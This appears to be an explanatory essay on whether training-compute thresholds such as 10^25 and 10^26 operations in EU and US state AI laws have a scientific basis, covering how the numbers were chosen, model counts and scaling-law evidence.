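# The scientific basis for sorting AI models by risk with exact compute thresholds

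## What compute thresholds are and what is claimed against them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. Developers who use more than that amount to train an AI model have extra duties that mostly don't apply below it. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. His successor revoked the order, but the state laws use the same figure.

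Thresholds like these sort models into risk tiers, which are legal classes that each carry their own duties. The sorting is a quick first check to decide which models get closer scrutiny. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so lawmakers use compute as a proxy because it is easier to measure. Whether this proxy suits the purpose is partly a scientific question. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) that there was little science behind it. She ran the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, and so had a professional stake in where thresholds are set. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), came out the same month and relies on her essay.

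### Counting operations

These laws measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" so that a developer cannot stay below the threshold by doing its arithmetic in whole numbers.

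A FLOP count measures an amount of work, not a speed, but the two are easily confused because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly spells out FLOPs as operations "per second". Under that definition, a threshold would depend on how fast the computer was rather than how much training the model had. If each chip in a data center sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, ten thousand chips need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. Twenty thousand need half as long, but the count is the same. Hooker grants that this makes the measure attractive to policymakers, because the number of operations does not change with the hardware, while the number of chips needed for a given job falls with every new generation.

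For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the count from two figures that the developer knows before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because at every layer the program has to compute both the corrections to the parameters and the error signal for the layer before. The rule leaves out some smaller computations and assumes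 that the model uses every parameter for every token, which some current designs do not.

The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under the EU threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens, 13 percent more, brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use, yet only the second starts out in the EU's top tier.

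The formula also shows how different two models at the same threshold can be. A model with 50 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens, while one with 400 billion parameters reaches it after little more than 4 trillion. The operation count doesn't distinguish between them, although the first model is smaller, takes less compute to run, and was trained on eight times as much data.

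### What each law does with its number

| Rule | Line | What follows for a model above it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk; duties of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological-sequence models) | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
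| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a public safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same as New York; above $500 million, also a yearly independent audit | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

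The EU rule is the most complex. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators must presume that it has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. Article 52 lets the provider contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Providers of models outside the class have lighter duties (documentation and a copyright policy), which begin at around 10^23 operations according to CSIS.

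These rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Other parts of the Act are still taking effect in stages. Legislators amended the law in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

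Executive Order 14110 used its compute threshold for a lighter purpose, deciding who had to report to the government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, lists the order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force. The order's influence outlasted its revocation. CSIS describes its threshold as the reference point for most of the state bills and as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were drafting their own chapter at about the same time.

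All three state laws have been enacted, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October, and their wording is nearly identical. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data and can adapt to many kinds of task. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the definition. The law firm guide Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use or host somebody else's model.

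New York rewrote its law, bringing it close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the new enforcement date. Illinois's governor signed the last of the three laws on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

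Each state law sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. Crossing 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer", which must publish a short transparency report with each new model (covering details such as release date, languages and intended uses) and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. Only a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also write and publish a safety framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and report regularly on the risks of using its models in-house. The Californian law applies to frontier developers below the revenue threshold too, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above it. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to developers above that threshold. Much of the sorting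 therefore depends on a company's revenue, which has no obvious bearing on how dangerous its model is.

Compute thresholds do not establish that models below them are safe. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and may then need separate legislation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that a model below a threshold is not necessarily free of risk.

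### The claim and its limits

Hooker concludes that there is at present "limited scientific support for using exact thresholds of compute alone to triage" different levels of risk. This conclusion ends a passage on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its compute, size or data. It is a good deal narrower than "compute thresholds are unscientific", which is how people often remember it.

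The word "exact" limits the claim to a single number with a sharp cutoff. A reader can accept the claim and still believe that a model trained with 10^26 operations is usually more capable and more worrying than one trained with 10^22. The step from that loose ordering to a cutoff at 10^25, which separates a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations from one trained with 1.02 × 10^25, lacks support. Elsewhere in the essay, "exact" also means that the number stays fixed while the technology changes. In this second sense, the laws are less rigid than her phrase "hard-coded" suggests. The Commission can amend its figure, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. New York and Illinois plan similar reports from 2028 and 2029. But the power to change a threshold does not guarantee that it will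 change. In the spring of 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update that experts and EU governments were urging, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Hooker objects to using compute alone, and would keep it in an index of risk alongside tests of what a model can do. In the three American states, the number of operations is the only thing that separates a frontier model from any other foundation model, and no official can add a dangerous model below the threshold or excuse a harmless one above it. In the EU, the threshold sets a model's initial classification, which the Commission and the provider can both argue to change. Hooker's objection therefore applies fully to the state definitions but only partly to the European one.

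The word "triage" limits the claim to using operation counts to decide which models deserve a closer look because they are riskier. It does not cover other uses the counts are good for, such as estimating the cost of a training run or planning how many chips to buy. The most common reply to her is that thresholds were only ever a first filter, but this reply is weakened by the fact that a first filter is a form of triage. The disagreement is over how accurate a filter has to be when a closer examination follows, which depends on how much harm is done by letting a dangerous model through or stopping a harmless one.

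The claim is that support was "limited" in mid-2024, which is weaker than claiming there was none. Later evidence could strengthen or weaken that support.

The essay also makes bolder claims. Its abstract calls thresholds, as governments have so far implemented them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This forecast about policy does not follow from the narrower claim, because a rule based on thin evidence can still do some good. The reporting duty in the American order, for instance, might have given officials useful information even if the number was arbitrary. Showing that evidence is missing is enough to defend the narrower claim but not the forecast, which needs evidence that the policy works badly. The essay has much less evidence of that kind, since hardly any developer was under a threshold duty when she wrote it.

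Hooker accepts that compute matters. She calls size the field's most dependable tool for improving performance, and she cites work showing that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data. But she argues that these harms appear far below 10^25 operations, so a threshold at that level does nothing about them. She also supports regulatory oversight of models. She objects to the thresholds of 2023 and 2024 partly because they missed nearly every model then in use, and her proposed scheme would guarantee that some current models are examined every year.

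The argument against compute thresholds rests on four premises. First, the relationship between compute and performance is weakening, because better data, better training methods and extra computation when answering let small models outperform much larger ones. Second, capabilities are hard to predict, because scaling laws forecast how well a model will guess the next word much more reliably than they forecast what it will be able to do. Third, the FLOP is a poorly specified measure, because the policies don't explain how to count when a system combines several models or when one developer continues another's training. Fourth, the policies gave no reasons for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number.

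These premises are separate objections. The relationship between compute and performance changes over time, so the right place for a threshold would keep moving even if everyone could predict capabilities perfectly from one month to the next. A regulator could fix the loose specification with a good technical standard, but that would not answer the other objections. The objection about missing reasons concerns how the threshold was documented, and a threshold can be sound even if nobody has defended it. This objection is also slightly overstated, since Cohere's primer quotes a Commission explanation, from a Q&A published alongside the law, that models above the threshold have capabilities nobody yet understands well enough. That gives some reason for a threshold, but it would support 5 × 10^24 equally well.

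### From operations to a tier

For a compute threshold to work, the number of operations has to predict what a model can do, that capability has to predict how dangerous the model is, and the danger has to justify a cutoff at this number rather than another. Cohere's primer describes the first two steps of the reasoning behind current thresholds in nearly the same terms, with compute as a proxy for capability and capability as an indication of risk. Article 51 likewise has the regulator presume "high impact capabilities" from the number of operations, and the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. The state laws leave out capability and attach duties about catastrophic risk directly to 10^26 operations. They define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as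 expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for general capability, and capability as a proxy for danger, and the correlation weakens at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that across a set of models compute correlates with capability at 0.8 and capability correlates with danger at 0.7. Both would count as strong relationships in most sciences. If the relationships are roughly linear and compute affects danger only through capability, compute correlates with danger at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring 0.56 gives the share of the variation in danger that compute accounts for, about 31 percent. A filter based on compute would then sort models by danger better than chance, but it would still misclassify many of them.

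Most of Hooker's evidence concerns the link from operations to capability. She offers less on the link from capability to danger, but one of her examples bears directly on it. If two models used the same training compute but only one had safety training, a threshold would put them in the same tier, although the one with safety training is much less of a threat. The two might score alike on every test of general ability, in which case even a perfect forecast of capability would not distinguish them. Cohere's primer adds that risk depends on the contents of the training data and the setting in which people use the model.

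Choosing the cut is a separate problem. Even if danger rose smoothly and predictably with compute, so that regulators could rank all models by their FLOP counts, they would have no reason to prefer 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. To pick a number, they would need something more, perhaps a known point at which danger jumps, or a judgment about how many harmless models it is worth burdening to catch a dangerous one. Evidence for one link does not support the others. A finding that compute predicts exam scores does not show that exam scores predict danger, and evidence for both would still not determine the cut. Each link therefore has to be checked separately, and the cut is the easiest place to start because there are records of how 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen.

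## How 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen and which models they catch

Hooker is right that no government that adopted a compute threshold explained in the legal text why it chose that number. The evidence on the officials' reasoning comes from a press report, a senator's remarks and a study for the European Commission. It suggests that they looked at the largest models of 2023 and set the thresholds near the compute used to train them.

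### Reasons for a threshold and reasons for a number

Lawmakers can have a good reason to use a compute threshold but no reason to prefer one figure to another. The EU's legislators wanted to cover models with "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). This definition compares models with each other, so it doesn't imply a particular number of operations. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes which computation to count (whatever is meant to improve a model's capabilities before release). The Commission later explained that such capabilities are still poorly understood, but that doesn't point to a particular number either.

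The US Commerce Department used 10^26 again in January 2025, in an export rule on the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the department considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. That would justify measuring compute, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than 3 × 10^25.

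In the findings that open *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The number then appears among the definitions without comment. The legislature was more forthcoming about how to revise it. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must aim to keep the term "frontier model" attached to models at the frontier, and it must weigh five considerations:

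- similar thresholds in other laws and standards
- the views of academics, companies and other interested parties
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

These are sensible administrative criteria, but none of them concerns the size at which models become dangerous. The department must also ensure that the definition reflects the scientific literature, so it could choose to consider that size too.

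The closest thing to a safety argument for 10^26 itself came from Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and an earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story, cites his written argument that the figure excluded many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm", and that developers or others had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities. This is a reason to set the threshold no lower than the training compute of the largest model that has passed such tests. It doesn't show that danger begins above that point, and it would have supported any number up to the compute of the next untested model. The argument also goes out of date, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. A good test result for a large model in 2024 is weak evidence about a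 model trained in 2026 with the same compute but better methods.

### GPT-4 and the two thresholds

*Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing on the American threshold. According to Scharre, a Biden administration official explained there that the threshold would miss the models of the time but would probably catch the next generation of state-of-the-art ones.

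The figures fit his account. GPT-4 was the most capable public model at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimated that OpenAI had trained it with 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Training compute had been doubling every six months, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, which came out 16 months after the order.

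The executive order set 10^26 as a temporary threshold. It also described the models of concern in words. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* lists the conditions, which include training on broad data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to turn these conditions into a technical definition, and 10^26 would apply until then. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to write such a definition. The number therefore substituted for a capability test that nobody could yet perform. The newsletter Understanding AI called it an arbitrary short-term threshold in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*.

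The reason for the European figure is less well documented. Erben and colleagues, experts commissioned by the Commission's research service, had to infer it. They write that legislators "likely" set 10^25 to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. This is plausible, since GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

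The EU's negotiators reached their final agreement in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed his order, so GPT-4 was the leading model when both governments chose their thresholds. The EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the American one was about five times GPT-4's. The EU probably wanted to cover the best existing models, and the US to start with the next ones. That explains the tenfold gap more simply than a serious scientific disagreement about where danger begins would.

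The thresholds also correspond to round sums of money. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the cost of reaching each one. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds models of this size. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 8 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He then added 50% for failed runs and other problems, which brought the totals to about $104 million for 10^26 and $10 million for 10^25. The higher figure is close to the $100 million that California's SB 1047 set as a second condition. Clark also predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run.

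### How 10^26 spread

Hooker attributes the spread of compute thresholds to the influence of the American order, and she suggests that the order's initial values shaped the debate in Europe. She cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who spoke of the order's "signaling power" in an article in *The Atlantic*. His remark is weak evidence that the values themselves had influence, because governments could take the order as a strong signal to regulate large models without accepting its particular numbers. The EU chose a different number, so it borrowed at most the idea of a threshold.

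The evidence is much better for the American states, because they copied both the number and the wording. New York's legislators at first added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a stronger one. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that they dropped both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's language. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House uses the same threshold. The Center concludes that these definitions have no strong technical basis.

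Copying the threshold lets a developer follow one definition across several states. But the number's appearance in three state laws is not independent evidence for it. California's instruction to consider thresholds in other laws could make the figure harder to change, because each state can point to the others.

### The Joint Research Centre's study

The study by Erben and colleagues is the most detailed official examination of the European threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it in 2025, but it presents the views of the outside experts who wrote it. One of the four authors, Jaime Sevilla, directs Epoch AI.

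The paper finds no clear answer to where the threshold should be. It says 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on what the regulator wants to achieve, but recommends raising it to 10^26. It argues that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By 2025 the existing threshold was catching too many, including models of the previous generation that "likely do not pose systemic risks", and regulators would not have the staff to examine them all thoroughly. The paper's forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the regulators' workload was very uncertain.

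This recommendation is based on the number of models and the regulator's capacity, not on tests of models between 10^25 and 10^26. The reasoning is much the same as for the original choice. According to the study, training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or 8- to 11-fold over the 18 months from December 2023 to mid-2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore have roughly restored its original position relative to the largest models. At the same growth rate, keeping that position would require a threshold between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 in December 2026.

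Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Limited staff is a reason to raise it, and so is society's growing ability to cope with capabilities that were once alarming. The paper asks the Commission which of two aims it has. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the aim is to examine the first models to enter new territory, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model that reaches a certain capability. The Act's definition of high impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, fits the first aim better.

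Erben and colleagues also consider how to keep the threshold current. A regulator could tie it to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it ten times lower, but this would make it harder for developers to plan and would let leading companies move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The regulator could instead review the threshold twice a year, each time allowing for the doubling of compute expected over the next six months. Erben and colleagues lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The Commission had not changed the threshold by late August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation still gave it as 10^25.

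### How many models are above each threshold

No model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order. In July 2024, Hooker expected the EU threshold of 10^25 to affect only a handful of models when the Act took effect. Epoch AI has since counted more than 30 models above that threshold. The first model it listed above 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025.

Many entries in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 are educated guesses, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 and labels the estimate "speculative". The probable range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model is above the American threshold of 10^26. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated the compute from the model's test scores. Such an estimate can help with a rough count of models above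 a threshold, but it can't be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will exceed 10^26. It first estimates the largest training run of each future year from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributes the other models below that maximum as they were distributed from 2010 to 2024, when a few models used nearly as much compute as the largest and many used far less. The researchers adjust this distribution for the number of models they expect to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, they draw the year's expected number of models from the distribution and count how many exceed the threshold.

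| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The counts rise mainly because the threshold is fixed while the compute used in the largest training runs grows, by a factor of 4.6 a year in the median scenario. A threshold equal to the largest run of one year is 22 percent of the largest run a year later, 5 percent after two years and 1 percent after three. It is soon within the range of compute that most developers use.

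The scenarios depend partly on judgment. Epoch AI compared them with forecasts by 13 of its staff, and reduced the assumed investment after finding that the first version would need an implausible amount of electricity. The projection leaves out many models that a regulator might count. It includes only publicly known models that Epoch AI considers notable, such as state-of-the-art or highly cited ones, and it counts each large training run once. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it, DeepSeek-R1, therefore count as one model. A regulator who treated each modified version as a new model would count more.

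A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. It uses the same Epoch AI database, so it is not an independent check. Newer counts above 10^26 are hard to find, and the Center for Data Innovation was still using the May 2025 projection in August 2026.

### A justification by size

Hooker's charge is correct about the legal texts, but the numbers were not picked at random. One argument for examining the largest new models first is that nobody has had much time to find out what they can do. But this argument depends on how a model compares with others at a given date, and officials had no finding that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The argument also does not determine an exact number, since any threshold between GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations and the compute used for the next generation, such as 5 × 10^25,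 would have served the American purpose.

A fixed threshold loses this justification as developers train more advanced models. GPT-4 was new and poorly understood in 2023, which was a reason to examine it closely. Years of public use have weakened that reason, but the compute used to train it is still above the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues propose basing the choice of threshold partly on risk. Regulators would assess the models above the threshold and raise it if they kept finding little danger. This could show that the threshold was too low, but regulators would also have to test models below it to find out whether it was too high.

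## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

The best evidence for using training compute to measure a model's ability comes from scaling laws. When developers train similar models with more compute, the models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and researchers can often predict a larger model's error before training it. But regulators want to know what a model can do. Compute may roughly rank models by ability, but setting an exact threshold also requires knowing how many operations it takes to reach a particular ability, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

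### The law for prediction error

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability of p, its error on that token is −log p, which is zero at p = 1 and grows as p shrinks. The average of these errors over a large sample of text is the loss, L. It depends on training compute C roughly like this:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The other term is the part that training can remove. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. If b were 0.15, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the removable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, a cut of about 29 percent. Cutting what was left by another 29 percent would take another tenfold increase in compute.

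To fit the law, researchers train a series of small models with different compute budgets and record the lowest loss they can get from each budget. They then use a program to find the values of E, a and b that best fit these points. On a plot of L − E against C with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line, which they can extend to a budget nobody has used yet.

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and other researchers soon found similar laws in other domains, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues popularized a version that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

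L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is proportional to N × D, so when a developer divides the budget optimally between N and D, loss follows the simpler law, with b = αβ/(α + β). The simpler law therefore describes only models whose size suits the amount of training data. Two models trained with 10^25 operations can have different losses if one is too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

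Kaplan's team concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters each team counted and how carefully it tuned its small models.

Lourie and colleagues tested how much the tuning matters. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different training settings at each size. With 4 settings per size they saw no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the performance of a model with 268 million parameters. They then fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because a distant forecast depends mostly on E, and the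 estimates of E varied widely. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but at any scale, no fit can estimate E precisely until the curve starts to flatten.

Even so, a regularity that spans many orders of magnitude is rare in this field, and it gives regulators a reason to measure compute. But the curve has no kink at 10^25 operations or anywhere else, and the removable error shrinks by the same fraction from 10^24 to 10^25 as from 10^25 to 10^26. Any justification for a specific threshold therefore has to come from what models can do.

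### Why lower error does not settle ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in ten thousand depends on knowledge of chemistry, a model can become much better at chemistry while its loss barely changes. Models trained on different text can also have the same loss but different strengths. Lourie and Cho's team cites a 2025 finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their training data is the same, and warns that this no longer holds when the data changes.

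In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on C4's own text, models from both collections followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When they measured loss on computer code in 100 programming languages, C4 appeared to be much the better training material. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4's text to code reversed which collection looked better. A regulator has to compare models from different companies, each with its own training data, so this problem affects nearly every comparison the regulator needs to make.

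Scoring adds more noise, even for models with identical data. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to test score on twelve multiple-choice tests with five families of models. It has three steps:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written. This is closely related to the loss and rises steadily with compute.
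2. The scorer discards everything except the answers on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The scorer marks the question as right if the correct answer has the highest probability, and otherwise as wrong.

Prediction gets harder from step 2 on, because the result also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. More compute raises the probability of the correct answer, but often also that of plausible wrong answers, by amounts that vary greatly from question to question.

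To measure the loss of predictability, Schaeffer's team calculated how closely the score on each question followed compute within a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions at step 1 but only 40 percent after step 2. Marking answers right or wrong reduced that share further. The shifts among wrong answers do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift matters only when a wrong answer is close to overtaking the right one. In principle, researchers could also forecast the probability of every wrong answer, but Schaeffer's team left open whether anyone can do this accurately.

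### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models perform no better than chance and models past some scale perform well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialized coding tasks among the reported examples. If a dangerous ability reliably emerged at a known number of operations, that would justify a threshold at that number.

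In 2023 Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that these jumps might be an artifact of the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. It assumes that a model's underlying skill z rises smoothly with its scale s, as z = a log s + b, and that the test awards a pass only if z exceeds some level τ. The test result then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single scale, even though the skill improves gradually. A milder form of this effect occurs in sums with ten-digit answers, where steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden improvement on whole sums. A model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time gets the whole answer right 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the time. At 95 percent per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 60 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent of the time.

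This explains some of the jumps, but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two broad knowledge exams with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, where jumps remain after a change of measure. It also questions the critics' strict definition of a jump, which required the whole range of scores to be more than 100 times the median gap between successive models. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent give a ratio of only 8.5, yet most people would call the last step a jump.

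*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a bigger problem for thresholds, which is that two training runs of a small model with the same number of operations can end up on opposite sides of a jump in ability. Researchers trained small models to add numbers, repeating the training from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters of better and worse models, even with a continuous measure of error. Nobody knows whether this also happens at 10^25 operations, because very few developers can afford to repeat a training run of that size many times.

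The mirage argument offers only limited reassurance about safety. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that choosing a measure also means deciding what counts as mastering a task. If a harmful task succeeds only when every step is right, pass-or-fail scoring is appropriate, and a steep rise in the pass rate is dangerous even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Evidence for real jumps also gives little support to the legal thresholds. None of these studies found an ability that appears suddenly at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Du's team found its tipping points at levels of loss, and the number of operations needed to reach a given loss depends on the data and the methods.

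### Hooker's statistical objections

Hooker criticizes the statistics behind scaling laws. Fits often rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a whole model, which is expensive. Results change when researchers make slightly different assumptions about the data. Policymakers also need forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, whereas developers mostly use scaling laws for modest tasks such as choosing how much text to use in their next training run.

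The complaint about sample size is the weakest. A few dozen precise points can determine a curve well, as they do for loss, and some recent studies use far more than 100 models. The evidence of unstable results has become stronger since she wrote. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling. In 45 of them the researchers fitted a power law, but most papers left out details needed to reproduce the result.

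Extrapolating over a long range can make forecasts much less accurate, depending on what is being forecast. If an estimate of b is off by 0.01, the forecast of the removable error is off by about 2 percent when extrapolating by a factor of 10 and 7 percent by a factor of 1,000. Errors of this size are tolerable in forecasts of loss, but they matter more on a test where a small change in probability turns wrong answers into right ones. Regulators need less extrapolation than they did in 2023. EU officials can now test models on both sides of their threshold instead of projecting from small ones.

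Hooker also writes that scaling laws have only been shown to hold for loss, but she makes an exception for code generation, which has improved along a fairly predictable power law over ten orders of magnitude of compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known case, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The scoring may have helped, because OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate. That measure registers an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, whereas a single attempt would almost always fail both times. Some individual problems still became harder for larger models while the average improved smoothly.

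Researchers have successfully predicted a model's performance across a thousandfold increase in training compute, which is about the range policy requires. But they did so for one company's models, on one kind of task, using a measure chosen because it changes smoothly with compute.

### Ordering models by compute

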